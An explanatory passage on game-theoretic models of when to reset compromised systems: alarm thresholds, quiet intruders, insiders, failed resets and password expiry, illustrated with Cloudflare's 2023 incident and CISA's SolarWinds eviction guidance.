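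Suppose that an intruder has a 10% chance of being inside a server this month. The server's alarm fires in 60% of compromises and in 5% of clean periods. Among 1,000 such servers, 100 are compromised and 60 of those raise an alarm, as do 45 of the 900 clean ones. The chance of compromise after an alarm is therefore 60/105, or 57%. If the alarm stays silent, the chance is 40/895, or about 4.5%. This calculation is Bayes' rule, which in general gives

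belief after an alarm = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the belief before the alarm, d is the share of compromises that set it off, and f is the share of clean periods that do.

Suppose that the defender loses 5 days of control by resetting, and that a reset prevents 30 days of intrusion if an intruder is inside. If the defender believes an intruder is inside with probability b, a reset prevents 30b days of intrusion on average, so it is worthwhile when b is above 5/30, or one sixth. After an alarm, the defender should reset, because it can expect to prevent 17 days of intrusion and lose 5 days of control. After a silent month, it should wait, because b is below one sixth.

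| Policy | Average net gain per server per month |
|---|---|
| Never reset | 0 |
| Reset every server | −2 days |
| Reset after an alarm | 1.3 days |
| Reset only the compromised servers (perfect detection) | 2.5 days |

Even this mediocre alarm provides half the value of perfect detection. Without the alarm, the defender would do best never to reset, since 10% is below the threshold.

How a defender should respond to an alarm depends on the system's prior chance of compromise. If that chance were 1%, one alarm would raise the defender's estimate only to 11%, and the defender should wait for more evidence. A second, independent alarm would raise it to 59%. If the prior chance were above 32%, the defender should reset even after a month without alarms.

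The threshold can also be calculated from monetary costs. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (Hossain and Calboreanu, 2026) works through an example loosely based on the 2023 attacks on the casino companies MGM and Caesars. The example starts with a 2% chance of an attack and an alarm that catches 90% of attacks and goes off 3% of the time when there is no attack, so one alarm raises the estimated probability of an attack to 37.9%. Isolating the network costs $15 million and an attack in progress causes an expected loss of $68.4 million, which puts the threshold at 21.9%. But the $15 million is roughly the ransom that Caesars paid, which is a poor guide to the cost of isolating a network. If isolation cost $45 million, the threshold would be 66% and a single alarm would not justify it.

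### When to recover a server

*Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) applies this idea to a service that runs as identical copies on several servers. The service keeps giving correct answers as long as no more than a set number of copies are compromised or crashed. Each server has a controller in a protected part of the machine that the intruder is assumed not to reach. Every minute, the controller counts the alerts, weighted by priority, updates its estimate of the probability that the copy is compromised, and decides whether to replace the copy with a clean one.

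The controller tries to minimize the sum of two penalties, one for each reset and one for each minute that a compromised copy goes without a reset. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that, under certain conditions, the best policy is to reset exactly when the belief reaches a threshold. One condition is that high-priority alerts become more likely during an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that this may not always hold, in which case a threshold policy may still work well but may not be the best.

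The controller must also reset each copy after a fixed maximum time, whatever the estimated probability of compromise. The threshold rises as this deadline approaches, because resetting ahead of schedule then prevents less intrusion. A weak alarm may therefore justify a reset early in the cycle but not near the end. In the example above, if a scheduled reset is due in 10 days, resetting now prevents at most 10 days of intrusion, and the threshold rises from one sixth to one half.

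Knowing that the best policy uses a threshold makes it much easier to find. With a deadline of 25 time steps, a search over thresholds took 15 minutes to reach an average cost of 0.18. A standard exact method took more than 12 hours to reach the same cost, and with no deadline it had not finished after 10,000 minutes.

Hammar and Stadler then built the system on 13 physical servers and attacked it with ten types of intrusion, which exploited weak passwords and known software flaws. They estimated how alerts behave from 25,000 samples, collected while simulated customers generated ordinary traffic. They report higher availability and lower operating costs than existing intrusion-tolerant systems, some of which reset on a fixed schedule.

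The intruder in these tests followed prepared steps. After taking over a copy, it chose at random whether to cooperate with the other copies, ignore them or send them random messages, and it did not try to keep the belief below the threshold. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) instead treats recovery as a game in which the intruder responds to the defender. It proves that an equilibrium exists and that the players' best responses still have a threshold structure. The right threshold may change, however, when the intruder is strategic.

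### Paying to check first

A company can often examine a machine for less than it costs to rebuild it, but basic FlipIt does not include this option. *Are We Compromised?* (Pham and Cid, 2012) studies a version of the game that does. *Reinforcement Learning in FlipIt* (Greige and Chin, 2020) also suggests adding a cheaper move that reveals the state of the game without changing it.

The value of a check depends on how uncertain the defender is. Suppose the defender in the earlier example can give up 2 days of control for a check that is always accurate. Checking first and resetting only if needed gains 25b − 2 days on average, compared with 30b − 5 for resetting immediately and zero for doing nothing.

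| Belief | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 8% | Do nothing |
| 8% to 60% | Check, and reset if an intruder is inside |
| Above 60% | Reset at once |

After an alarm, when the defender's belief in a compromise is 57%, the check is barely worth its cost. A check that cost more than about 4.2 days would never be worthwhile, because that is the most the information can be worth, even at the threshold where the defender is indifferent between resetting and not resetting.

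Checks quickly lose their value if they miss intruders. If the same examination misses one compromise in five, it is worth paying for only when the belief is between 10% and 30%. At 57%, it is a waste of money because a clean result would lower the belief only to 21%, which is still above one sixth, so the defender would reset the server anyway.

### Intruders who stay quiet

An intruder who knows that alarms lead to resets has reason to avoid triggering them. They can work slowly, use stolen passwords during office hours, or leave a machine alone for weeks. A threshold rule that relies on the alarm's past performance may then do worse than resetting on a simple schedule.

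Suppose the earlier server has a 10% chance of a new break-in every month, and any intruder stays until the next reset. The 60% detection rate applies separately to each month the intruder is inside. The defender has detected no intruder since the last reset.

| Silent months since the last reset | Belief if intruders set off the alarm 60% of the time | Belief if they set it off no more often than normal activity does |
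|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 19% |
| 3 | 7% | 27% |
| 6 | 8% | 47% |

When the intruder is noisy, the absence of alarms is evidence against a compromise. The defender's belief that the system is compromised levels off at about 8%, so the defender never needs to reset without an alarm. The absence of alarms carries no information about a quiet intruder, and the belief passes one sixth after two months. The threshold rule then amounts to a reset every two months, and the extra resets after occasional false alarms have no benefit.

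Using the first column against the second kind of intruder is dangerous. A defender who waits for alarms would remove the noisy intruder after 1.7 months on average, but the quiet one would last 20 months, until a false alarm triggered a reset. The defender's calculated belief would stay near 8% for most of that time.

An intruder can gain from this even if it sometimes sets off the alarm. If it does so in fewer than 43% of months, a defender who knows the true rate should sometimes reset without an alarm, but one who still assumes 60% never will.

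An intruder trying to avoid setting off alarms may copy less data or take longer to reach other machines, so alarms can reduce the damage even when they rarely lead to detection. But relying on them instead of scheduled resets is risky. Hammar and Stadler's maximum time between resets is a sensible safeguard because it limits how long an intruder can stay if the assumptions about alerts turn out to be wrong.

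### Learning a schedule from experience

Belief thresholds require the defender to know how often intruders break in and how often they set off alarms. In other research, the defender or the intruder learns from the results of its own moves.

The defender in Zheng and colleagues' model tries long intervals first because they reveal more. If the defender resets after 30 days and learns that the intruder got in on day 12, it can calculate that a 20-day interval would have allowed 8 days of intrusion and a 10-day interval none. If it had reset after 10 days, it would have learned only that the attack took more than 10 days.

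Zheng and colleagues' logarithmic limit on the loss from learning applies when the defender chooses from a fixed list of intervals. Their guarantee is weaker when the defender can choose any interval in a range, with the loss growing at most in proportion to the number of resets raised to the power 2/3. With 1,000 times as many resets, this bound is 100 times as large, so the average loss per reset still shrinks toward zero.

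Learning this way exposes the system to long intrusions at the start, when the defender knows least. It also depends on attack times coming from a fixed distribution that the intruder doesn't control. An intruder who could delay its attacks during the learning period might teach the defender that long intervals are safe. Zheng and colleagues' guarantees do not cover attackers whose behavior changes arbitrarily over time, which they describe as a harder problem.

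*QFlip*, from 2019, assumes even less initial knowledge. It uses Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how good each action has been in each situation and updates the table as it plays. The situation is the time since the program's own last move, the time since its opponent's last known move, or both. At each tick, the program either moves or waits. It receives a penalty for moving when it already has control and a reward for taking control back.

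The program plays the role that FlipIt usually gives to the intruder, although a defender could use the same method. Its opponents follow fixed rules:

| Opponent's moves | Result |
|---|---|
| Every 50 ticks, when a move costs the program 25 | Close to the best possible benefit of 0.48 |
| Exponential gaps averaging 100 ticks | Close to the best possible benefit, but slowly when moves are expensive |
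| Gaps drawn evenly from a range | 15% more benefit than Greedy |
| Gaps drawn from a bell curve | A benefit of 0.76 |

Greedy, the FlipIt paper's strategy of optimizing only the next move, did worse in several of these tests even though it is given the opponent's spacing rule in advance. Against a periodic opponent, it sometimes drops out of the game by mistake, and it does so half the time when the opponent moves every 50 ticks and a move costs 25.

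The program needs a lot of practice. With the best settings, it learned to follow the periodic opponent in about 8,000 ticks, or 160 of the opponent's moves. At one reset a month, that would take 13 years. A person who saw the dates of three or four resets would probably spot the pattern. When the program tracked both players' last moves so it could face any of these opponents, it needed about 10 million ticks to come close to its best results against the last two in the table.

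Greige and Chin replaced the table with a small neural network, which can estimate the value of new situations. Their learner plays the defender, which earns 1 point for each tick in control and loses 4 points for each move. Against opponents who moved every 10 to 100 ticks, or at exponential intervals, its score rose toward the maximum, and it beat Greedy without being given the opponent's rule. They also ran games with up to four players.

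In the game, the defender wins if both players move on the same tick, which makes the defender's task easier than it would be in practice. Against an intruder who attacks every 50 ticks, the defender can learn to reset on exactly those ticks and never lose control, for an average score of 0.92, but a real defender could hardly time resets so precisely.

When the intruder attacked every 3 or 4 ticks, the defender program learned to stop moving and accept a score of zero. Greige and Chin had expected it to match the intruder's pace, and they hoped in later work to prevent it from stopping. But stopping was the right strategy for the game as they defined it. Each move took 4 points off the defender's score and won at most 4 ticks of control, so moving could not make a profit.

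These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. More capable learning methods could probably find the same strategies with less practice, but they would still need an opponent to practice against. All the opponents in the results above followed fixed rules, whereas a real intruder may change its behavior once the defender has adapted to it.

*QFlip* mentions several studies in which people played FlipIt as defenders against an automated intruder that moved periodically. If the defender learns when the intruder last moved, the best response is to reset immediately after each attack, provided that the interval between attacks is longer than the reset's cost. These games can test whether people discover a regular rhythm and avoid wasted moves, but not how well they would do against an intruder that notices their behavior and changes its timing.

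### Practicing on staged attacks

More recent work learns from staged intrusions instead of real ones. For *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout*, Hammar and Li (2026) ran 50 copies of a service on a testbed and recorded the alerts during staged failures, including cyberattacks and power outages, over 24,386 steps of 30 seconds. They used these measurements to build a simulation. Before each decision, a program simulates both resetting a copy and leaving it alone, assuming that later decisions follow a simple rule, and picks the action with the lower expected loss.

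Their model also drops the assumption in Hammar and Stadler's earlier work that copies fail independently. Copies that run the same operating system, for example, may share a weakness. In the simulations, a healthy copy has a 5% chance of failing in each step, plus 5 percentage points for each failed copy linked to it. An alert on one machine is therefore a reason to suspect the machines linked to it.

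The simple rule used for comparison resets any copy once the belief that it is compromised exceeds 90%. Looking ahead reduced the total cost from 56.8 to 38.2 with seven copies, but only from 139.3 to 127.8 with 30.

The 90% rule is a weak baseline. The model's penalty is 1 for an unnecessary reset and 0.2 for each 30-second step that a failed copy is left alone. Ignoring the risk of interrupting the service, a reset that saves only one step of failure is worthwhile when the believed probability of failure exceeds 83%. A failed copy stays failed until it is reset, so a reset can save more than one step and be worthwhile at lower probabilities. A lower threshold might have achieved part of the improvement over the 90% rule.

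Deciding resets separately for each copy can also be harmful, because a copy is out of service during its reset and too many resets at once can interrupt the service. Hammar and Li raised the penalty for such interruptions and had each copy's controller decide on its own, on the assumption that the others would follow the 90% rule. With 70 copies, the cost rose from 413.2 under the simple rule to 590.6. It fell below that of the simple rule when a neural network better predicted the other controllers' decisions.

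### Insiders

An employee who helps the intruder can undermine both schedules and alarms. The simplest way to help is to lower the cost of an attack, for instance by handing over a password. In the earlier example where a reset costs 1 unit of time and an attack costs 1.5, a defender can announce a reset every 3 units and keep a benefit of almost 2/3. If an employee halves the cost of an attack, the defender must reset twice as often to keep the intruder out, and its benefit falls to 1/3. If the defender doesn't know about the employee and keeps to the old schedule, the intruder starts attacking again.

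An insider can also sell information about resets. *Stealthy Attacks with Insider Information*, by Feng, Zheng and colleagues, models an intruder who notices each reset only after a random delay and then retakes the system instantly. The defender resets at exponentially distributed intervals. An insider can shorten the delay by tipping off the intruder, who pays for the help, or lengthen it by giving the system extra protection. The insider also receives a share of the defender's benefit, and helping the intruder reduces that share.

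Suppose resets come every 20 days on average and the intruder usually takes 10 days to notice one. In the model, the intruder then controls the system two thirds of the time. An insider who cuts the delay to 5 days raises that share to 80%, and one who extends the delay to 20 days lowers the share to 50%.

Feng and colleagues find that insiders with a small stake in the organization tend to help the intruder and those with a large stake tend to help the defender. They conclude that intruders will approach less powerful employees, and they recommend separating duties and monitoring suspicious behavior. That conclusion depends on their using a single number for both the insider's share of the benefit and the insider's influence on the intruder's delay. A system administrator may have great influence but no stake beyond a salary, and would then be both useful to an intruder and relatively cheap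 to recruit.

Their numerical results need more caution. In one case, a powerful insider's help keeps the intruder out until a reset costs 14.2 units of time, compared with 7.6 without the insider. But the formula behind these figures appears to be wrong. It calculates how long an attack lasts by subtracting the average delay from the average gap between resets. With exponentially distributed gaps between resets, an intruder who notices a reset can still expect a full average gap before the next one, however long the delay was. A longer delay makes the intruder miss more resets, but it does not make an attack less profitable once the intruder has noticed one. The insider can therefore reduce the intruder's share of the time but cannot drive it out in this way.

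Jiao and colleagues consider an insider who takes or leaks part of what the defender controls. They distinguish a malicious insider who steals for personal gain, a corrupt one whom the intruder pays, and an inadvertent one who leaks by accident, for example by clicking on a phishing link. If the leaked fraction is g and resets are cheap enough, the defender's equilibrium benefit is

1 − g − k0/k1

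In the example with k0 = 1 and k1 = 1.5, a 20% leak lowers the defender's benefit from 0.33 to 0.13. The defender still resets every 3 time units, but the intruder attacks every 3.6 units instead of every 4.5. A leak of a third or more leaves the defender with no benefit. More frequent resets do not stop the leak, because the insider has legitimate access.

Cheaper resets can leave the defender worse off when the insider is malicious. Suppose that stealing is worthwhile for the insider only if the defender controls the system more than 70% of the time, and that the insider can take up to half of what the defender holds. If a reset costs 65% as much as an attack, the defender is in control 67.5% of the time, the insider steals nothing, and the defender's benefit is 0.35. If the reset cost falls to 25% of the attack cost, the defender is in control 75% of the time, but the insider takes half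 and the defender's benefit drops to 0.25. This effect disappears if the insider is corrupt or careless, because the behavior of those insiders doesn't depend on how much the defender controls.

The defender may not know which kind of insider it faces, so Jiao and colleagues assign a probability to each kind and calculate a single strategy for all of them. In 100 simulated cases, this strategy always gave the defender a higher payoff than the strategies designed for a known type. They picked the costs from a range in which their theory predicts that result, so the simulation mainly confirms the algebra.

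Neither insider model includes alarms, although the rules that trigger them may be among the most valuable information an insider could sell. In the monthly example, if the defender reset only after alarms, an intruder who learned how to avoid triggering them could expect to stay 20 months instead of 1.7. A compulsory reset every two months would limit each stay to two months, even if the insider had also revealed the reset date.

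## Checking that a reset removes the intruder

A compulsory reset every two months limits an intruder's stay to two months only if the reset removes the intruder. Resets always succeed in FlipIt, but real ones can fail. A technician may rebuild a laptop from a stored copy that already contains the intruder's program, or a company may change one password when the intruder has two.

### Resets that sometimes fail

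Suppose each reset removes the intruder with probability q, whatever happened at earlier resets. It then takes 1/q resets on average to remove it. If resets come at equal intervals of δ and the intruder gets in at a random moment, its average stay is

δ × (1/q − 1/2)

This triples from half an interval when every reset works to one and a half intervals when only half of them work.

Unreliable resets also raise the cost of deterrence, because the defender must reset more often. A blind intruder drops out when its average stay is worth less than the cost of an attack, so the longest reset interval that keeps it out shrinks from 2k1 to 2k1 × q/(2 − q). The last two columns below use the earlier example, in which k0 = 1 and k1 = 1.5.

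| Chance that a reset works | Resets needed on average | Average stay with a reset every 30 days | Longest interval that keeps the intruder out | Defender's benefit at that interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 15 days | 3 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 22.5 days | 2 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 2 | 45 days | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 285 days | 0.16 | −5.3 |

At 50%, the resets needed to keep the intruder out use up the whole value of the system.

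The table is optimistic because it assumes that each reset has an independent chance of success. Suppose a company rebuilds its laptops every month. Half of its intruders have only a program on a laptop, and the other half also have a stolen token for the company's cloud e-mail. The first rebuild evicts half of the intruders, just as it would if every rebuild had an independent 50% chance of success. After six rebuilds, independent chances would leave only one intruder in 64, but half of this company's intruders remain. For an intruder with a token, q is zero, so rebuilding laptops weekly or daily wouldn't help.

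The same thing happens in a variant of FlipIt where reinstallation can remove an intruder who used an unknown flaw, but a patch can't. A defender who only ever patches loses the machine for good the first time the intruder uses such a flaw.

Suppose the defender loses 1 day of control to a patch and 4 to a reinstallation, and a quarter of intrusions rely on unknown flaws. Patching removes three intruders out of four for a quarter of the lost control, but it never removes the fourth. A defender who patches monthly and replaces every sixth patch with a reinstallation loses 6 more days of control a year than one who only patches, and no intruder can stay longer than six months. The variant models the intruder less convincingly, because van Dijk and colleagues let a published exploit succeed against a machine that the defender has just patched.

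### Hundreds of footholds

To evict an intruder from a network, the defender has to remove every foothold, because the intruder needs only one to keep access. If the intruder has a foothold on each of 500 machines, and each rebuild independently has a 99% chance of removing it, the chance of removing them all is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. On average, five footholds survive.

| Footholds the intruder holds | Chance of complete eviction, each removal 99% reliable | Chance of complete eviction, each removal 99.9% reliable |
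|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

Few intruders would set up 500 footholds, so the bottom row is close to a worst case. An intruder with five footholds is much easier to remove, but the defender seldom knows which five machines to clean and may have to rebuild all 500.

Running a second campaign straight after the first raises the chance of complete eviction from 0.7% to 95%, because each foothold has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of surviving both. If the defender waits three months, the intruder may use the surviving footholds to spread again. If it does, the second campaign is no more likely to succeed than the first, and at that rate removing the intruder would take about 150 campaigns on average.

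The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If they all come from one cause, such as a contaminated copy of the software, a campaign cleans either every machine or none. If the risk of such a failure is 1%, the chance of complete eviction is 99%, even with 500 footholds. On the other hand, an intruder who expects a clean-up has reason to put a foothold where the defender is least likely to look, and the average reliability then overstates the chance of removing it.

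### New passwords that resemble old ones

Many people who have to change a password only slightly alter the old one, so a thief who knows the old password can try likely alterations. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, measured how often this would work. They obtained 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months. They recovered as many passwords as they could and kept the 7,752 accounts in which they knew at least one password that the owner had later replaced. They used a program to find the most common alterations in four fifths of these accounts and then try them on the rest.

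Given an old password and unlimited guesses, the program found a later password for 41% of accounts, taking under three seconds on average for each success. A thief can make unlimited guesses when, for example, the password protects a file they have already copied. Login pages usually allow only a few attempts. The program found the later password within five guesses for 13% of accounts and within ten for 18%.

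The 41% probably overstates the problem, because the sample leaves out the quarter of accounts whose passwords were hardest to recover. If the method had failed on all of them, the rate would have been about 31%.

Stronger passwords didn't reliably help. Zhang and colleagues sorted the accounts into five groups by estimated password strength. The program found a later password for 54% of accounts in the weakest group and 22% in the next weakest, but for 40% to 44% in the three strongest. They suggest that people who have put effort into inventing a good password are reluctant to invent another, though they say this needs more testing.

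A password change locks out a thief limited to ten guesses about 82% of the time. The failures are not independent, since some people create each new password by altering the old one. Among accounts whose owners had already done this once, unlimited guessing found a later password 63% of the time.

An 18% failure rate can make a barely worthwhile reset schedule lose money. In the earlier example, resetting a password every 10 days on average, at $17 per reset, stopped a thief from buying replacements at $20 each and left the defender a benefit of $0.30 a day. If the thief notices each reset at once and can guess 18% of the new passwords for free, the thief has the account 18% of the time without buying any. The defender then gets only 82% of the account's value, but the resets still cost 85% of it, so the defender loses about 6 cents a day.

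In *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the guideline SP 800-63B-4, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now forbids organizations that follow it from making users change passwords periodically. They must still force a change when there is evidence of compromise. They must also reject common or previously compromised passwords, and require at least 15 characters when a password is the only protection.

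Under this rule, a thief who leaves no evidence can keep an account indefinitely. Scheduled changes would have shut out many such thieves, although the North Carolina figures show that expiry achieves less than its users assumed. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier reports that frequent changes lead people to write passwords down or choose very simple ones.

### Keys that a computer generates

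None of this is an argument against rotating keys that a computer generates at random. A new 128-bit key is equally likely to be any of about 3.4 × 10^38 values, whatever the old key was, so knowing the old key doesn't help a thief guess the new one. NIST's rule against periodic changes covers only passwords, which it defines as secrets that a person is meant to choose and then memorize or record.

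Key rotation can also fail when a system calculates each new key from the previous one. Van Dijk and colleagues note that forward-secure protocols protect the keys of earlier periods but not those of later ones. A thief who copies the current key can calculate the next one, so rotation protects old messages but does not remove the intruder. Key-insulated and intrusion-resilient cryptography protect both earlier and later keys by involving a second party in each update.

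Rotation also fails if the service keeps accepting the old key, or if the thief can read the new key where the company stores it. The defender can check for the first mistake by trying to log in with every old key after the rotation and confirming that none still works.

### Four credentials at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, rotated its credentials incompletely in 2023. In October an intruder stole credentials from Okta, which manages employee logins for other companies, and used one to enter Cloudflare's systems. Cloudflare reported at the time that its response team had quickly identified the full scope of the compromise and contained it.

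*Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Cloudflare's later account by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, explains that the company meant to rotate all of the thousands of credentials exposed in the theft. Cloudflare missed one access token and three service accounts (accounts used by programs, not people), all four of which staff wrongly believed were unused.

The reset was careful by most standards. If there were 4,000 credentials, the company replaced 99.9% of them. But believing that a credential is unused is a poor reason to leave it active. Disabling an unused credential does no harm, and if it turns out to be in use, something stops working and reveals the mistake.

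The intruder began trying the leftover credentials on November 14 and reached the company's internal wiki and bug database the next day. It then added footholds of its own. The clean-up began after an automated alert at 16:00 UTC on November 23.

| Foothold | Intruder had it from | Cloudflare closed it | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service account missed in October | October 18 | November 23, 16:35 | 35 minutes |
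| New account made to look like an employee's | November 16 | November 23, 17:23 | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Remote-control program on a server | November 22 | November 24, 11:59 | 20 hours |

The intruder's last known activity was at 10:44 on November 24, about 18 hours after staff disabled the service account. The intruder had created the fake employee account in case the company disabled the service account. Resetting only the credential that set off the alarm would have left the intruder with two other ways in.

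Cloudflare did most of the work after the intruder had gone. From November 27 to January 5, much of its technical staff worked on a project called "Code Red". They rotated all of the more than 5,000 production credentials, examined 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion, and reimaged and rebooted every machine in the company's global network. The intruder had also tried and failed to reach equipment in a new data center in São Paulo. Cloudflare sent that equipment back to the manufacturers. They found nothing, but Cloudflare replaced it anyway.

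As far as anyone knows, this second effort did not remove an intruder. CrowdStrike, a security company that Cloudflare brought in to check its findings, saw no sign of the intruder after the morning of November 24. In FlipIt's terms, Cloudflare made thousands of wasted moves. It could not have known that in advance, and its October assurance had already proved wrong.

Prince and colleagues write that the resets were also meant to stop the intruder from using what it had found to get back in. The intruder had looked through documents about remote access and network management and had gathered 76 collections of source code, which Cloudflare treated as stolen. Without the resets, returning might have been easier than the original break-in. FlipIt leaves this out, because in the basic game the intruder's move cost is the same every time.

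Because the company missed four credentials in its October rotation, it eventually had to replace thousands and rebuild a global network. A defender deciding how much to spend on checking a reset should compare that cost with the cost of the larger clean-up that a failed reset may require.

### Planning before acting

Cloudflare closed each foothold soon after finding it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommended a more deliberate approach after the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders added malicious code to network-monitoring software used by many government agencies and companies. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

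CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) divides the work into three phases. Before eviction, the defender looks for the intruder's activity, identifies trust relationships in the network, and prepares. During eviction, the defender removes the intruder from its own machines and cloud services, which includes rebuilding devices. Afterward, the defender checks that the eviction worked. CISA tells agencies to follow the steps in order.

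Suppose an intruder has a program on a company's login server and a list of administrators' passwords. If the company changes the passwords first, the program can copy the new ones, and the intruder can use them to return after the server is rebuilt. If the company rebuilds the server first, the intruder can log in with the old passwords and reinstall the program. Each reset works on its own, but doing one after the other doesn't remove the intruder in either order. The company has to cut off the intruder's access and complete both resets before reconnecting.

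This is one reason that eviction is so disruptive. CISA's *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders* warns executives that the network will have to be off the internet for several days, and SecurityWeek estimates three to five. The models usually give a reset a fixed cost, but for an organization that can't work offline, a complete eviction may cost far more than the rebuilds and password changes alone. The cost to an AI lab would depend heavily on how long its staff could work without a connection.

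Acting piecemeal also warns the intruder. Van Dijk and colleagues observe that defenders try to hide what they have discovered, because an intruder who learns of it can change methods and evade detection again. At Cloudflare, the intruder read internal tickets about rotating secrets and the company's response to the Okta breach. An intruder with such access may learn of a clean-up in advance.

Suppose a defender knows of all three of an intruder's footholds and closes one a day, and the intruder has a 50% chance of noticing each closure. If it notices while it still has a foothold, it opens a new one that the defender doesn't know about. The defender therefore removes the intruder only if it misses both of the first two closures, which has a 25% chance of happening. If the defender closes all three at once, the intruder has no access left to open another.

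The intruder remains inside while the defender prepares for a simultaneous closure. If a failed eviction gives the intruder another 100 days, the piecemeal approach allows 75 more days of intrusion on average, while two weeks of preparation followed by a clean eviction allows 14. But this comparison treats every day of intrusion as equally harmful. When the intruder is about to copy something irreplaceable, disabling an account within 35 minutes may be the better choice, even if it alerts the intruder.

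### A checklist for eviction

Jermaine Roebuck, CISA's associate director for threat hunting, said in a statement carried by MeriTalk that organizations often struggle to identify the right steps for removing an intruder and to take them in the right order. On July 30, 2025, the agency released free software to help (CISA, *Eviction Strategies Tool Released*, 2025).

A defender enters what investigators have found out about the intruder's methods, and the software returns a list of countermeasures. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool* describes a catalog of more than 100, each with the preparation it needs and the risks of carrying it out. A few entries from the CISA catalog show how many separate resets a single cloud account system may need:

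| Step in the catalog | Foothold it closes |
|---|---|
| Revoke Microsoft 365 refresh tokens | A token that keeps a program signed in |
| Unenroll a suspicious multifactor device | A device the intruder registered to approve its own logins |
| Rotate secrets for applications | Credentials that belong to a program and not to a person |
| Rotate federation service certificates | A stolen certificate that vouches for users to other services |

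A company that changes every employee's password may still leave an intruder other ways back in. CISA's catalog of countermeasures makes a defender less likely to forget a known kind of foothold. But the catalog depends on what investigators have already found, so it can't supply the right step for a foothold that nobody has noticed. CISA also tests the countermeasures in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through an incident, but this is a weaker test than removing a real intruder.

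### Silence after an eviction

CISA's SolarWinds guidance has agencies keep a closer watch for 60 days after an eviction because this intruder had shown "extreme patience with follow-on activity" (CISA, quoted by Alder in *The HIPAA Journal*).

Sixty days without an alarm are stronger evidence that the eviction worked if a surviving intruder would have been active. Suppose the defender is initially 80% confident that it worked. If a surviving intruder would set off an alarm in 60% of months, two silent months reduce the chance that one remains from 20% to about 4%. If it would do so in 10% of months, the chance falls only to about 17%, and reaching 4% would take about 17 months. Against an intruder known to be patient, a second round of resets may therefore be a better use of money than monitoring for longer.

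Published figures on how long intruders stay can also mislead a defender, because they measure dwell time, the period between the start of an intrusion and its discovery. At Cloudflare, dwell time was nine days counting from the intruder's first attempts to use the leftover credentials, or 36 days counting from the theft at Okta. Neither figure includes the last day, when the company knew about the intruder but hadn't yet removed it.

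Typical dwell times are calculated only from intrusions that somebody discovered. Suppose 80 extortionists announce themselves after 5 days, 20 spies each stay for 400 days, and investigators find all the extortionists but only half the spies. The median dwell time in the 90 known cases is 5 days, even though the spies account for 95% of all the days that intruders spend inside.

In this example, fully effective resets every 60 days would cut the spies' average stay from 400 days to about 30. Most of these evictions would not appear in the statistics, because the defender would remove the spies without knowing they were there. A defender who took 5 days as the usual length of an intrusion would see little point in these resets, since most intruders would be gone before the next one.

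## When stolen data cannot be taken back

A reset ends an intruder's access to a system but does nothing about files the intruder has already copied. Resets every 60 days might cut a spy's average stay to about 30 days, but that may still be more time than the spy needs to copy the files.

Suppose two intruders each control a company's server for a tenth of the year. One reads mail as it arrives and misses 90% of it. The other copies the customer database on the first afternoon and gains nothing after that. In FlipIt, every day of control is worth the same, so the defender's score is the same in both cases, even though resets limited the damage only in the first.

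A defender can make some stolen data worthless, for instance by replacing the SecurID tokens whose seeds the RSA thieves took. Nothing similar works for a medical record, a product design or a program's source code, so the thief can use the copy for as long as the information matters.

### Leaks that build up during an attack

*FlipLeakage* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2016) models information that leaks before the intruder has full control. The intruder sees every reset and immediately starts a new attack. A complete takeover takes an exponentially distributed time, during which the intruder's share of the resource rises steadily from zero to one. The intruder then earns a one-time reward, as when a thief works out a key and can decrypt all the messages saved so far. After that, the intruder earns a steady income until the next reset.

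Resets in this model are also imperfect. The intruder keeps a fraction α of the ground gained before the reset and starts the next attack from there. Farhang and Grossklags assume that the defender knows nothing about α, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaged over α, the defender's benefit from resets at intervals of δ is

1 − 3δ/(4t) − k0/δ

if the attack takes a time t that is longer than δ, and

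t/(4δ) − k0/δ

if it takes less. The best interval balances these over all the times an attack might take.

Farhang and Grossklags find that the defender should reset more often when attacks are faster, up to the point where defending the system is no longer worthwhile, and less often when resets cost more. In one of their examples, attacks take 100 days on average, if their unit of time is 30 days.

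| Cost of a reset, in days of control | Best interval in the paper | Best interval, recalculated | Defender's benefit, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26.1 days | 26.5 days | 0.37 |
| 12 | 44.0 days | 47.2 days | 0.20 |
| 21 | Never reset | 87 days | 0.06 |
| 30 | Never reset | Never reset | 0 |

The recalculated columns start from the paper's payoff definitions. The paper's condition for the best interval appears to contain an algebra mistake. The mistake hardly matters when resets are a small burden, but in the third row it leads the defender to abandon a system still worth defending. With the correction, the defender should give up only when the burden of a reset outweighs about 28 days of control.

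A more serious problem with the model as an account of theft is that the intruder's progress does not accumulate across resets. Suppose an attack takes 100 days and the defender resets every 30. The intruder controls 30% of the resource just before a reset. If α is one half, the intruder starts the next attack at 15% and again reaches 30% just before the following reset. The intruder never gets past 30%, whatever the value of α, whereas a thief who kept each piece of a copied file would finish in the fourth interval.

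After a reset, the defender's benefit also recovers, as if the intruder no longer had the leaked information, and the intruder's one-time reward never counts as a loss to the defender. An intruder who takes over again collects the reward again, which makes little sense if the reward comes from a file it already has. Farhang and Grossklags's model therefore describes access that grows during an attack better than it describes the permanent loss of data.

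### Secrets that lose value with age

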